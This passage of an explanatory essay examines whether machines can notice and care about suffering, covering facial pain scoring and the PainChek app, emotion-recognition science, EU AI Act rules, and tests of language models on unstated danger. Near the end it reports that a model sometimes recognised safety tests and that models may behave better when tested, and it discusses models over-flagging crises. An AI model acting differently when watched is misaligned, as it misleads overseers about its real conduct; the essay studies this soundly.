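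Even that might not be enough, because being open to harm seems to help with caring only if the harm matters to the one who suffers it, and many philosophers think this requires feeling. A houseplant regulates its water, heals its wounds and can die of neglect, so in some sense it can be harmed, but nobody expects sympathy from it. If the project succeeds, it therefore creates an ethical problem, since a robot that really could be hurt would be one more thing that suffers. For this reason, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it.

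### Where consciousness comes in

As of 2026, there is no agreed test for whether a machine is conscious. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew fourteen indicators of consciousness from scientific theories. They judged that no system of that time was a strong candidate, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the indicators. Models have improved greatly since then, but the question remains open because the main disagreement is about what consciousness depends on. Some researchers think the right kind of information processing would be enough. Others, such as the neuroscientist Anil Seth, suspect that only living things can be conscious.

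Asking the model doesn't help much either. It has learned from a vast amount of human writing about feelings, so it could describe grief whether or not it had any. The internal emotion states that Sofroniew and colleagues studied in Claude influence what it writes, but we can't determine from this whether those states feel like anything.

Most of what a witness needs to know about suffering doesn't require consciousness. A model could recognise that the chest pain may be serious, and that the user is playing it down, without being conscious. Only knowing what the pain is like seems to require experience, and even Danziger's patients, who were conscious, may have lacked that knowledge.

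It is harder to say whether caring requires consciousness, because the word has two meanings that usually go together in people. If caring means being reliably disposed to act for someone's good, even when that is inconvenient, an unconscious machine might do it, and Montemayor and colleagues would have to object to its motives on other grounds. If it means minding what happens to the person, it is difficult to see how anything could do it without being conscious, although people who think emotions are judgements might disagree.

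Keeping someone company depends most directly on consciousness, because someone has to be there. Consciousness might not be enough, since a conscious machine could conceivably be unable to feel pain or loss. Maggie could reasonably enjoy talking to such a machine about her knee, and it might be interested in what she said, but she would still have reason to want Anne home by six.

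## Recognising pain and emotion from faces and voices

Many nursing-home residents with dementia can't tell anyone that they are in pain, so staff look for signs of it, and some now use software to help. *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor* (Hoti, Vahia and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than two million assessments of 89,230 residents, which staff in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom made between 2018 and 2023 with one such app, PainChek. An app like this only has to be right about who is in pain. It doesn't need to share the pain or keep anyone company. But it is hard to check whether its assessments are right.

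### From a face to a score

Much pain software relies on the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue of facial movements that psychologists compiled for human coders. According to *Survey on Pain Detection Using Machine Learning Models*, it distinguishes 44 movements, called action units or AUs, and trained coders mark when each one starts, when it stops and how strong it is. Kenneth Prkachin, who also worked on the study of people born without a sense of pain, and Patricia Solomon used it on 129 people with shoulder pain, as *Classification of elderly pain severity* recounts. They found six action units that went with pain and combined them into an index, usually called the PSPI:

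PSPI = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43

AU4 is a lowered brow, AU6 raised cheeks, AU7 tightened eyelids, AU9 a wrinkled nose, AU10 a raised upper lip and AU43 closed eyes. Coders grade each from 0 to 5, except closed eyes, which they score as 0 or 1. "Max" means that only the larger of the two numbers counts. *SynPAIN* (Taati, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) lists the muscles behind each movement. The two movements in each pair use closely related muscles, so taking the larger number presumably avoids counting one effort twice.

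Suppose a camera films Maggie, the mother with the bad knee, as she gets out of her chair. In one frame, her brow lowering is rated 3, her cheek raising 2, her eyelid tightening 3, her nose wrinkling 1 and her lip raising 2, and her eyes are closed. Her score is 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 9, out of a possible 16.

The index adds up how far a few muscles have moved at one moment, so Maggie's score doesn't mean that she feels nine-sixteenths of the worst possible pain. A man squinting into low sun might score 2 for a lowered brow and 3 for tightened eyelids, for a total of 5, and someone peacefully asleep scores 1.

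Human coders take a long time to code even a short video, so researchers often use software instead. *ReMiX-MAE* (2026) uses a program called OpenFace to estimate the action units in each frame, and discards any frame in which OpenFace failed to find the face or reported low confidence. OpenFace doesn't measure closed eyes directly, so the researchers substitute its signal for blinking. They then calculate the index for every frame and smooth the result over a tenth of a second. Most of their recordings contained almost no high-scoring frames, because pain appeared in brief, scattered peaks that would be easy to miss if a patient were filmed for only a few seconds.

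The software also makes mistakes about the movements themselves. *The Delaware Pain Database* compared OpenFace with human coding of 100 pictures, half of them showing painful expressions. Agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.45 for a lowered brow but only 0.06 for a raised upper lip. The human coding recorded a lowered brow in 98 per cent of the painful expressions and 72 per cent of the others, so a lowered brow alone is weak evidence of pain.

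In *Pain E-motion Faces Database (PEMF)*, people who posed a pained face lowered their brows and tightened their eyelids more than people did when researchers hurt them with a laser or pressure. A system that measures pain by these movements might therefore score a good actor higher than a real patient.

Some newer systems skip the action units and rely on a neural network's own measurements. One standard test uses recordings of healthy volunteers exposed to painful heat. *Potential applications of artificial intelligence in pain management* reports that in 2022 a model distinguished no pain from the strongest heat 73.2 per cent of the time, where guessing would be right about half the time. *ReFace* (2026) notes that adding bodily signals such as heart rate or skin conductance has improved results. Such signals could help when a face stays still, though fear and exertion also make people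 sweat, which raises skin conductance.

### An app for people who can't describe their pain

PainChek combines a camera with a checklist. A member of staff points a phone or tablet at the resident's face for three seconds, and the software looks for nine facial movements. The staff member then goes through a list of 33 other signs, such as crying, restlessness and altered sleep, and ticks those present. The app doesn't detect crying from sound. Each sign counts for one point, and the app classifies a total of 0 to 6 as no pain, 7 to 11 as mild pain, 12 to 15 as moderate pain and 16 to 42 as severe pain.

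A face with all nine movements would therefore score 9, which counts as mild pain. Any higher category requires a person to tick at least three items. The published results are for a trained observer using an app, so they can't show how well the camera would do alone.

In *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025) tested PainChek on 63 people with dementia in two London hospitals. The patients' average age was 84, and only one could give consent personally. The researchers compared PainChek with PAINAD, a short checklist on which an observer rates breathing, voice, face, body language and how easily the patient can be consoled. The scores had a correlation (where 1 would be a perfect match) of 0.53 when patients were resting and 0.79 after they had moved.

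Two pain assessment tools can correlate moderately and still disagree widely about who needs help. At rest, 86 per cent of the PainChek ratings were "no pain", but PAINAD's usual cut-off indicated pain in 40 per cent of the patients. Either PainChek missed patients who were in pain or PAINAD flagged patients who were not, and the patients couldn't resolve the disagreement by saying how they felt.

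Two people using PainChek on the same resting patient chose the same category 78 per cent of the time. Kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was only 0.15, because two raters will often agree by chance when nearly every patient is rated "no pain". A statistic better suited to such uneven data gave 0.76, which Sampson and colleagues considered substantial agreement.

They then removed six items that require someone to have known the patient for a week, including altered routines and prolonged resting. The two raters' total scores agreed better without them. The researchers suggest that such items may be less useful in hospitals, where staff have often only just met the patient. But Anne would notice these signs, such as when her mother stops using the stairs. A hospital that dropped the items would get more consistent scores but lose some of the information that family members can provide.

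A larger American study followed 103 residents with moderate to severe dementia in five nursing homes. Each week one rater used PainChek while another, who didn't know the first one's result, used the Abbey Pain Scale, an older observer's checklist. Mak, Burack and colleagues (2025), in *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool*, some of whom worked for the company, reported these rates of agreement:

| Abbey category | Agreement with PainChek |
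|---|---|
| No pain | 92.7% |
| Mild | 69.1% |
| Moderate | 75% |
| Severe | 83.3% |

The result for mild pain missed the target the researchers had set in advance. The figure for severe pain is less reassuring than it looks, because Mak and colleagues also give a predictive value of 38.3 per cent for that category, meaning that when PainChek reported severe pain, the Abbey rater usually hadn't. The researchers attribute this to how rarely severe pain occurred. PainChek acknowledges on a support page, *Supported App Versions Operating Systems and Devices*, that the small number of cases leaves the app's ability to assess severe pain uncertain. The study also excluded anyone who couldn't make facial expressions, for example because of a facial palsy.

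In October 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the company to market the app for nursing-home residents with moderate to severe dementia who can't communicate verbally. The order (FDA, 2025) permits the app only as an aid to trained staff and warns that a falsely low score could leave someone's pain untreated. It also requires makers of such software to test it against "a relevant clinical reference standard".

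### What counts as the right answer

For most patients, the best available standard for judging pain is what they say. But *Faces of Pain in Dementia* points out that self-report is often neither valid nor reliable in advanced dementia, which is why people want software to recognise pain. Researchers then have to use another observer's judgement as the standard, or the strength of the heat they applied to a volunteer. *Pain in 3D* (2025) notes that the strength of a stimulus may not match either the expression or the pain the person feels.

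The Abbey scale is itself an uncertain standard. The Canadian reviewers Brett and Severn note that it is widely used in the UK, although national guidelines there did not recommend it. In the American study, repeated Abbey ratings of the same residents were less consistent than repeated PainChek ratings. When the two tools disagreed, PainChek's rating may sometimes have been correct.

Such a study can show that the app is about as good as a trained observer with a checklist, but not that it is better. If the app detected real pain that the Abbey rater had missed, the researchers would have to record it as the app's mistake, and if both missed the pain, they would record a success.

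Some comparisons are close to circular. Hoti and colleagues found that residents whom staff had marked as "distressed" had twelve times the odds of moderate or severe pain. But marking a resident as "distressed" adds a point to the pain score, so some link was bound to appear. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. The overlap also matters because a resident may be distressed about her husband's death without being in physical pain.

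Doctors face the same problem when they judge a patient's pain without software, and they can still gather evidence from several imperfect checks. In London, the average PainChek score rose from 3.6 at rest to 5.3 after movement. We would expect this rise if the score tracks pain, since moving a sore joint hurts, but the raters knew when a patient had moved. A better test would be to give some patients pain relief without telling the raters which ones, and see whose scores fell.

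### Whose faces the software has learned

A system trained on young faces may misread the wrinkles on older ones. Taati and colleagues report that one of the most widely used collections of pain videos comes from only 25 people with shoulder pain, and another from healthy adults aged 20 to 65. The average long-term care resident is over 83. An earlier paper, *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions of Pain*, compared a commercial program with human coders and found that the program was less precise on older faces. The paper suggested that the program still needed a human observer.

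Taati and colleagues made 10,710 artificial portraits with an image generator, balanced by age, sex and ethnicity, and ran existing pain detectors on them. They found substantial differences in performance between groups, which smaller collections could not reveal. Adding artificial faces of the right age to the training examples also improved one measure of accuracy on real patients by 2.4 percentage points. However, because the researchers asked the generator for faces "in pain" or for particular movements, the portraits show how people expect pain to look and how software depicts it, rather than people who were actually in pain.

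Another remedy is to compare each face with a neutral picture of the same person. One system that Taati and colleagues describe does this, so that a permanent frown line doesn't count as a lowered brow. The comparison gives the system a little of the constancy that Burge requires of perception, at least for facial movements. At the time of their paper, researchers were testing the system in four nursing homes in Saskatchewan.

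PainChek says that age, gender and race did not affect its results in the American study. It also says the participants were less diverse than the US population. A study of 103 people might detect only large differences between groups.

People are also biased when they judge pain. In *An Eye Tracking Investigation of Pain Decoding*, observers judged that older people were in more pain than younger ones, and that older people with dementia were in the most pain. Yet they spent less time looking at the facial signs of pain in those with dementia. Software that learned from these observers' ratings could copy their assumptions about old age and still appear accurate.

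### Whether emotions show in the face

Pain may be one of the easier states to recognise in a face. According to the survey of pain detection mentioned above, a pained expression conveys something specific to pain and is more than a general grimace. Anger and sadness may be harder to recognise, because people express them in more ways and often have reasons to hide them.

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence on emotion in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019). They accepted that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but found the link too weak to support the common belief that anyone can read a person's emotion from the face. Barrett has said that angry people scowl less than 30 per cent of the time on average. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have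 a stomach ache, and facial expressions vary with culture and situation. According to the Association for Psychological Science's press release *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019), software might therefore detect the movements of a face without detecting what they mean psychologically.

Barrett and other colleagues later studied how professional actors portray emotions. Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* reports that the actors portrayed the same emotion with many different expressions, and that similar expressions did not reliably go with one emotion. If each emotion had its own expression, the actors should have scowled for anger and only for anger.

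Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues replied in 2019 that most of the research had covered only six emotions and a few fixed poses, and that people express far more through changes in face, voice and posture. In 2021 Cowen and other colleagues used a neural network to look for sixteen kinds of expression in six million online videos from 144 countries. Each kind tended to appear in particular situations, such as weddings or sports contests, and about 70 per cent of this pattern was shared across twelve regions of the world.

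This is good evidence that some links between expressions and situations are widespread. It is weaker evidence about feelings, because the researchers knew what sort of event each video showed but not what the people in it felt. A bored wedding guest may smile as much as a happy one. The two sides can both be right if faces give some information about emotion on average, but too little to judge what one person feels at one moment.

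Nurses rarely have to judge from a face alone, and newer systems often combine the face with the voice or the words. This answers part of Barrett's criticism, since a system can use the extra information to distinguish a scowl of anger from one of concentration. But voices present a similar difficulty. In a 2024 contest to recognise eight emotions in natural podcast speech, the winning system scored about 0.36 out of 1 on a measure that rewards finding each emotion and penalises false reports of it. The organisers based their labels on which emotion listeners said they heard. Newer models may score much higher on such a test and still have learned only how speakers sound to other people, who would miss a widow's grief if her voice were steady.

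### Where European law draws the lines

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats emotion and pain differently. Article 5 bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 44, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems. It lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which are also the main faults that Barrett and her colleagues found in the evidence.

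Recital 18 lists emotions such as happiness, anger and shame, and excludes "physical states, such as pain or fatigue". It also excludes the mere detection of an obvious expression, unless someone uses it to infer an emotion. Suppose software connected to an office camera measures AU4, the lowering of the brow, in a worker's face. It could report "brow lowered", "angry" or "in pain" from the same measurement. The ban applies only if it reports "angry", because the other two reports fall outside the definition.

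Legislators made this distinction for practical reasons, since they wanted to allow systems that detect when a pilot is falling asleep. The distinction is harder to defend for pain, which the International Association for the Study of Pain defines as partly an emotional experience. The scientific doubts about reading anger from a face also apply to pain, though perhaps less strongly. This ban would not cover an employer who used a camera to find out which warehouse workers had bad backs, though other laws might.

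The wording is also unclear. EUobserver points out that the ban refers to systems that "infer" emotions, the Act's general definition covers those that "identify or infer" them, and Recital 44 uses "detect". The European Commission's guidelines distinguish identifying from inferring, but say that the ban and the definition should be read together. The definition covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so it doesn't seem to cover a chatbot that works out from an employee's typed words that he is miserable.

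Article 5 also bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, where this materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. These categories resemble the labels that Rogers and her colleagues criticised. A program that detected an old man's confusion and talked him into a ruinous loan would be an obvious violation. The ban covers only exploitation, so a system that failed to detect his confusion would not break it.

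Both bans have applied since February 2025. Uses of emotion recognition that the Act permits, such as medical ones, generally count as high-risk and require testing and oversight. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

### What the staff still have to do

Sensing systems can register facial movements, and the better ones can probably detect some pain from them. They reveal much less about what the pain means to the person. A PainChek score of 9 could come from a stiff neck or a broken hip, and it doesn't show whether Maggie would rather put up with the pain than be made sleepy by the tablets. The nurse still has to find out what hurts and decide what to do. Sampson and colleagues warn that detecting pain is not enough without guidance on how to treat it.

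The nurse also has to answer for the result, and the app makes part of this harder. If Anne asked why nobody had noticed her mother's pain, the nurse could explain why she had left "restlessness" unticked, since she had watched Maggie herself. But she could say only that the app had found none of the nine facial signs in three seconds.

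## Tests of whether language models notice danger that is not stated

A pain app can measure a person's face, but a text chatbot has only what the person types, and people often leave out the worrying part. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a study of 35 consultations in British general practices in which only four patients raised everything they had meant to. The others often kept back a fear about the diagnosis or a fact about their lives at home.

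Researchers have tested whether language models notice unstated danger, using methods from questionnaires to long conversations with simulated patients. All these tests examine what a model writes, so they can show something about whether the model registers a danger and understands what it means for the person, but very little about whether the danger affects the model.

### Empathy questionnaires

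Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, gave eleven language models psychological tests meant for people. One of the three tests of cognitive empathy uses short stories about misunderstandings, white lies, double bluffs and persuasion. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all got full marks on this test. The paper reports that they beat every human group, but those groups were all children, and the highest-scoring group was British eight-year-olds.

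Another test, which asks what emotion a situation is likely to cause, allowed a fairer comparison with people. GPT-4o got 80 per cent right, while psychology students at the University of Sydney averaged 71 per cent. Results on pictures of people's eyes were more mixed. GPT-4o recognised sadness every time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only a quarter of the time.

To measure affective empathy, Williams and Rosman used the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, in which respondents rate how often each of sixteen statements about their reactions to other people is true. Psychology undergraduates scored about 44 out of 64. GPT-4o scored 14, the highest of any model, and five models scored 0. Williams and Rosman conclude that language models have much less affective empathy than people.

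The questionnaire can't support that conclusion. A student who says she gets upset when a friend is upset can draw on memories of when that happened, even if she exaggerates a little. A model's answer depends heavily on how its developers trained it to describe itself, and many developers train their assistants to say they have no feelings. Telling the same model to play a soft-hearted nurse would probably raise its score. So a low score is no better evidence that a model feels nothing than a high score would be that it feels a lot.

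The scores of 0 are also odd. Half the statements describe indifference, and the scoring reverses them, so someone who answered "never" to every statement would get 32. To score 0, a respondent would have to claim to be always indifferent to others, unless the researchers counted a refusal to answer as zero. Microsoft's Copilot did well on the stories but scored 0 here, which probably reflects how it describes itself more than what it can do.

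Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) complain in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* that AI evaluations often fail to define what they measure, and that it is tempting to define a concept by whatever is easy to measure. One of their two example concepts is "digital empathy".

Survey answers can make a model look cold in other ways too. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) gave models short descriptions of people with mental health conditions and asked, for example, whether they would work closely with the person described. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38 per cent of the time. Every model always objected to someone with alcohol dependence marrying into the family, although language models have no families. Moore and colleagues caution that survey answers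 are not the same as behaviour.

In *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) gave three models a standard test of whether someone can tell a good reply to a suicidal person from a bad one. According to RAND's *AI Models Are Skilled at Identifying Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025), two of them scored close to mental health professionals, and sometimes above them. But many people can spot a bad reply without being able to write a good one. The people in the test are also already expressing suicidal thoughts, so it doesn't measure whether a model notices danger that is not stated.

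### A loss followed by a factual question

In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues tested how models reply when they do have to notice unstated danger. A psychiatrist on the team wrote ten messages, two for each of five kinds of symptom. In one, the user mentions losing a job but says nothing about wanting to die, then asks a factual question. Most people could ask it innocently, but the answer might help someone planning suicide. The researchers counted a reply as appropriate if it withheld the information.

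GPT-4o and the Llama models replied appropriately to the messages suggesting suicidal thoughts about 80 per cent of the time. They did worse with delusions, where GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model replied appropriately about 45 per cent of the time. Sixteen human therapists who took the same test replied appropriately 93 per cent of the time across all the symptoms. Chatbots offered to the public as therapists did so only about half the time.

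In one reply to the job-loss message, GPT-4o said it was sorry, suggested a mental health professional, and then gave the information the person had asked for. It acknowledged the loss, but the loss did not change how it answered the question. A friend who understood the message would have asked why the person wanted to know.

Under this scoring, however, a model that refused everyone who asked this question, including a student who needed the answer for homework, would have passed. To show that the model took the loss into account, the researchers would also have had to ask the question without mentioning the loss.

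A second study by McBain and other colleagues, published in August 2025, tested how chatbots respond to questions about suicide. PsyPost reports that thirteen clinicians rated thirty questions by the risk that a direct answer could help someone harm themselves. The researchers then asked each of three chatbots every question a hundred times. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports that ChatGPT and Claude always answered the least risky questions directly, and that none of the three chatbots answered the most dangerous ones. Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025) reports that the chatbots were less consistent on questions of intermediate risk.

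The clinicians gave each question one rating, regardless of who might ask it. But a question about suicide statistics is harmless from a journalist and may be worrying from someone who has just been bereaved. The study therefore shows whether chatbots sort questions as clinicians do, but not whether they notice that a particular person is in danger.

These models are all old now, but *Beyond Simulations* (2026) put the same thirty questions to newer ones. GPT-5 answered nine of them directly, GPT-5.1 five and GPT-5.2 seven. On a separate set of prompts about self-harm and suicide, 12 per cent of GPT-5's replies contained harmful material, compared with 44 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 29 per cent for GPT-5.2. Newer models are not always safer, at least on tests like these.

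### Danger that emerges gradually

Many people reveal signs of danger over several messages, mentioning a bad night and, an hour later, a skipped meal. Peart and colleagues tested whether language models notice such signs, with help from three mental health support workers in London. They scripted a 21-message conversation in which a young person asks for everyday help, such as how to reply to a friend or what to cook with pasta and an egg. They then added five remarks suggesting depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, depending on the version. In the depression version, the user mentions avoiding people, poor concentration, a poor appetite, low motivation and bad sleep, none of which amounts to a crisis on its own.

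In half the tests, all five worrying remarks came in the last message, and in the other half, one came in every fifth message. The rest of the conversation was identical. Two of the support workers decided what a good final reply would do in each case, from gently suggesting support to dealing with the person's safety before the task. The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations in June and July 2026, including some with no worrying remarks.

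| Model | Met the standard, remarks together | Met the standard, remarks spread out | At least suggested support, remarks spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

When the remarks were spread out, the support workers barely changed their expectations, but every model's replies became weaker, though Claude Sonnet 5's only slightly.

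The models may have noticed the danger more often than the figures of 3 and 6 per cent indicate. GPT-5.5 suggested some kind of support in 71 per cent of the spread-out conversations, but usually less firmly than the support workers wanted. Grok 4.3 did worse on this simpler measure, since 57 per cent of its final replies didn't acknowledge the distress.

The researchers also scored only the last reply. A model that had told the user to see a doctor ten messages earlier would get no credit for it, and might reasonably not repeat the advice. This could explain part of the drop, but is unlikely to explain all of it, because a fifth sign of depression gives more reason to worry. The grades may also be biased, since a Claude model assigned them and Claude models came first and second. The first author checked 80 of the grades without knowing how the remarks had been delivered, and agreed closely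 with them.

Other studies have had similar results. Peart and colleagues describe one by Liu and others, in which three assistants intervened appropriately 87.5 per cent of the time when messages about suicide risk came as a single prompt, but 50 per cent of the time when the same messages came as a five-turn conversation. In another, by Wei and others, the signs of danger were details whose meaning depended on the user's culture. GPT-4o mentioned the risk of suicide in 8.3 per cent of its replies, and GPT-5 in 41.7 per cent. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) tested more than forty language models on excerpts from Chinese group chats, and found that they assessed risk less well without the surrounding conversation. Some of the most serious signs emerged only after several messages.

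Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) reached a much more positive conclusion in *K-Bench*. They tested 33 models in 125 configurations on 200 simulated patients, whose problems emerged over up to 20 turns. Some patients were suicidal, harming themselves, misusing drugs or alcohol, or suffering violence at home, and 40 were not at risk. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, just under 99 out of 100, although it had met the support workers' standard in only 3 per cent of spread-out conversations.

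The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. A K-Bench patient has come to talk about their troubles, so distress is already the subject of the conversation. Peart's user wants to know what to do with an egg, and the model has to decide whether to change the subject. GPT-5.5 may be very good at discussing distress and much worse at bringing it up. Peart and colleagues switched off the models' extra reasoning before each reply, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, since extra reasoning didn't improve K-Bench results on average.

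K-Bench also found that models were much better at recognising a risk than at finding out more about it. They averaged 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement, which includes recognising the risk. They averaged 79.9 for exploring it, for instance by asking how immediate it was and who could help, and the worst model scored 22. Many models could apparently tell that something was wrong and sound sympathetic, but did not ask enough about the risk.

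### When a model sees a crisis that isn't there

A model can also overestimate danger, for example by giving a helpline number to a junior doctor who writes after a night shift that the canteen lasagne will finish her off. *Copewell* (2026) reports a small test of a support chatbot, run by its own developers. The chatbot caught every crisis in the test but scored only 68 per cent on exaggerations by frustrated people, which it tended to treat as emergencies. In a study covered by the review of suicide risk assessment, three chatbots underrated the most urgent cases among military veterans and overrated the least urgent. GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran, regardless of urgency.

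A model that relies on a stock reply can make both errors at once. Judd, Vaz and colleagues tested an open-source model in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025). Whatever risk people described, the model nearly always expressed empathy and told them to contact an unspecified source of help. But it often failed to acknowledge that the risk was suicide, and it seldom invited people who disclosed such a risk to keep talking. Someone with an urgent problem would have received much the same answer as someone with a mild one.

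It isn't always clear whether a model errs by continuing a conversation with a suicidal person or by ending it. Judd and colleagues worry that a model which stops talking to suicidal people may stigmatise them. Peart and colleagues, summarising the same research, count it as a shortcoming that 14 per cent of replies "still encouraged the user to continue interacting". Ending the conversation might lead someone to see a doctor, or it might leave them alone at night.

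Recognising a risk can even make a reply worse. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) examined GPT-4o mini's replies to Reddit posts about suicidal thoughts and flagged 37.7 per cent of them for inattention to the person. This rose to 55.1 per cent when the prompt added only a classification of the risk, and fell to 1.2 per cent when it added guidance on how to respond. The model could evidently write more attentive replies, but the risk classification alone did not make it do so.

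A test that measures only missed dangers favors models that flag people too readily. A model that answered every message with a helpline number would never miss anyone in danger. Testers therefore need to measure both sensitivity (the share of people in danger whom the model flags) and specificity (the share of everyone else whom it does not flag).

Few conversations involve a crisis, so even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can raise more false alarms than true ones. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 150 people in every 100,000. A detector that caught all 150 but wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others would raise nearly 5,000 false alarms, about 97 per cent of its total. That may be acceptable if the system responds with a kind question, but not if it calls the police.

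How many false alarms are acceptable depends on who deals with them. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) argues that when software flags calls for a supervisor, catching dangerous cases matters more than avoiding unnecessary alerts, since a needless review takes only a few minutes. A chatbot usually has no supervisor, so the alert goes straight to the user. A widow who writes that she still cooks for two and gets a list of emergency numbers in reply may decide not to mention her husband again.

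Existing benchmarks give false alarms little weight. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli et al., 2026) compared clinicians' and AI ratings under VERA-MH, a benchmark for simulated conversations about suicide. VERA-MH's scoring guide rates a missed danger as high in potential harm, and a false alarm as "suboptimal but low potential for harm". This is sensible for any one conversation, but it could understate the total harm across millions. In K-Bench, the questions about risk don't apply when a simulated patient is not at risk, so a model that treats that patient as suicidal loses no points on its risk score. Other parts of the scoring, such as those for supportive conversation, might still penalise it.

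The two Claude models in Peart's test might likewise have done well partly because they are quick to raise concerns in general. Peart and colleagues recommend that future tests include users who mention something mild, such as one late night, to see whether a model that responds well to scattered signs of distress also interrupts people who are fine.

### What a good score shows

A model may have been trained on the test itself. The stories and questionnaires that Williams and Rosman used come from published psychological research, so the training data could include both the questions and discussions of the answers. Moore and colleagues published their ten messages, so later models could be trained on them. Vowels and colleagues try to prevent this by keeping their patients' instructions and the transcripts private. This makes the test harder for outsiders to check, but a high score is more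 likely to carry over to new patients.

Developers also train their models specifically for crises. OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts, and reported that GPT-5's compliance with the company's rules on delusions, psychosis and mania had risen from 27 to 93 per cent on its own tests. Such training is reasonable, but it may teach a model to recognise only emergencies that resemble its examples. In a study by Li and others that Peart and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1 per cent of explicit statements of suicidal thoughts and 51.9 per cent of implicit ones. Peart and colleagues suggest that companies concentrate on explicit statements partly because rules about them are easier to write, test and defend in court.

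A model might also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during safety tests that it seemed to be in a test. Test conversations about distress can be easy to recognise as artificial. Peart's scripted user can't react to what the model says, so if the model asks whether they are all right, their next message is still about the pasta. In the VERA-MH study, clinicians gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism. If models are more careful in tests, the published scores are too high, and researchers would need to compare models' replies in tests with their replies to real users.

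The human standard for these tests is also uncertain. In K-Bench, pairs of clinicians gave the same rating of suicide risk only 65.7 per cent of the time, mostly because they disagreed about how urgent the risk was. A British inquiry found that, of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services, staff had judged 88 per cent to be at low or no immediate risk when they last saw them. As with the pain scales, a model that agreed perfectly with the experts would share their mistakes. None of these tests shows that a model can predict what a particular person will do, and it would be unfair to expect a good listener to do so.

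### The same words from different people

Better controls would rule out some of the simpler explanations for a high score. For *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*, Holley, Daly and colleagues (2025) wrote 125 artificial journal entries that varied in the severity of suicidal thoughts, length, readability and use of emojis. Researchers can use such a set to check whether a model has mistaken a long or gloomy-looking entry for a dangerous one.

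A stricter control is a matched pair, in which the final message stays the same and only the person's circumstances change. Suppose two people write, "Can you help me get out of Saturday?" One said earlier that she has flu. The other has mentioned over several weeks that he has stopped seeing friends, sleeps badly and no longer cooks. A good reply would help both with a polite excuse but ask only the second how he is. If a model asks both or neither, the earlier messages did not affect whether it asked.

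The same method would fix the job-loss test. Researchers could send four versions of the message: with both the loss and the risky question, with only the loss, with only the question, and with neither. If a model responded cautiously only when the message contained both, it would be hard to attribute the caution to a forbidden topic or a sad word. The model would have used one fact about the person to interpret another, which is a large part of understanding a situation.

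A single pair is still easy to pass by luck or, as with Maggie's stairs, by adding one more sign to a list, so researchers should describe the circumstances in many ways. One man might say that he has stopped seeing friends, and another that he has eaten lunch in his car since June. The tests should also include pairs that have nothing to do with mental health. For example, "Is it all right to skip dinner?" is an ordinary question from someone who had a large lunch, but skipping dinner could be dangerous for someone who takes insulin.

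Even with good pairs, a model may fail because it doesn't connect the remarks, or it may connect them and keep to the task because its developers told it to. Peart and colleagues point out that in their published guidelines, OpenAI tells its models never to override what the user has asked for, while Anthropic asks Claude to volunteer information that a user would want. The researchers can't show that this explains the difference between the companies' models, but they propose testing it by giving one model the same spread-out conversations twice, first with an instruction to look out for the user's wellbeing and then with an instruction to help only with the task.

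If GPT-5.5 replied much more firmly under the first instruction, that would show it could already connect the remarks, and its developers could fix much of the problem by changing its instructions. If it still offered only recipes, the researchers would have to look at its internal activity to tell whether it had missed the signs or registered them without acting on them.

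## What language models represent when a person describes danger or grief

For each token, a language model computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and updates it at each layer. A concept such as France or anger often corresponds to a direction in these activations, meaning that a certain combination of the numbers increases when the text concerns that concept. A probe is a simple classifier or direction used to detect a concept from the activations.

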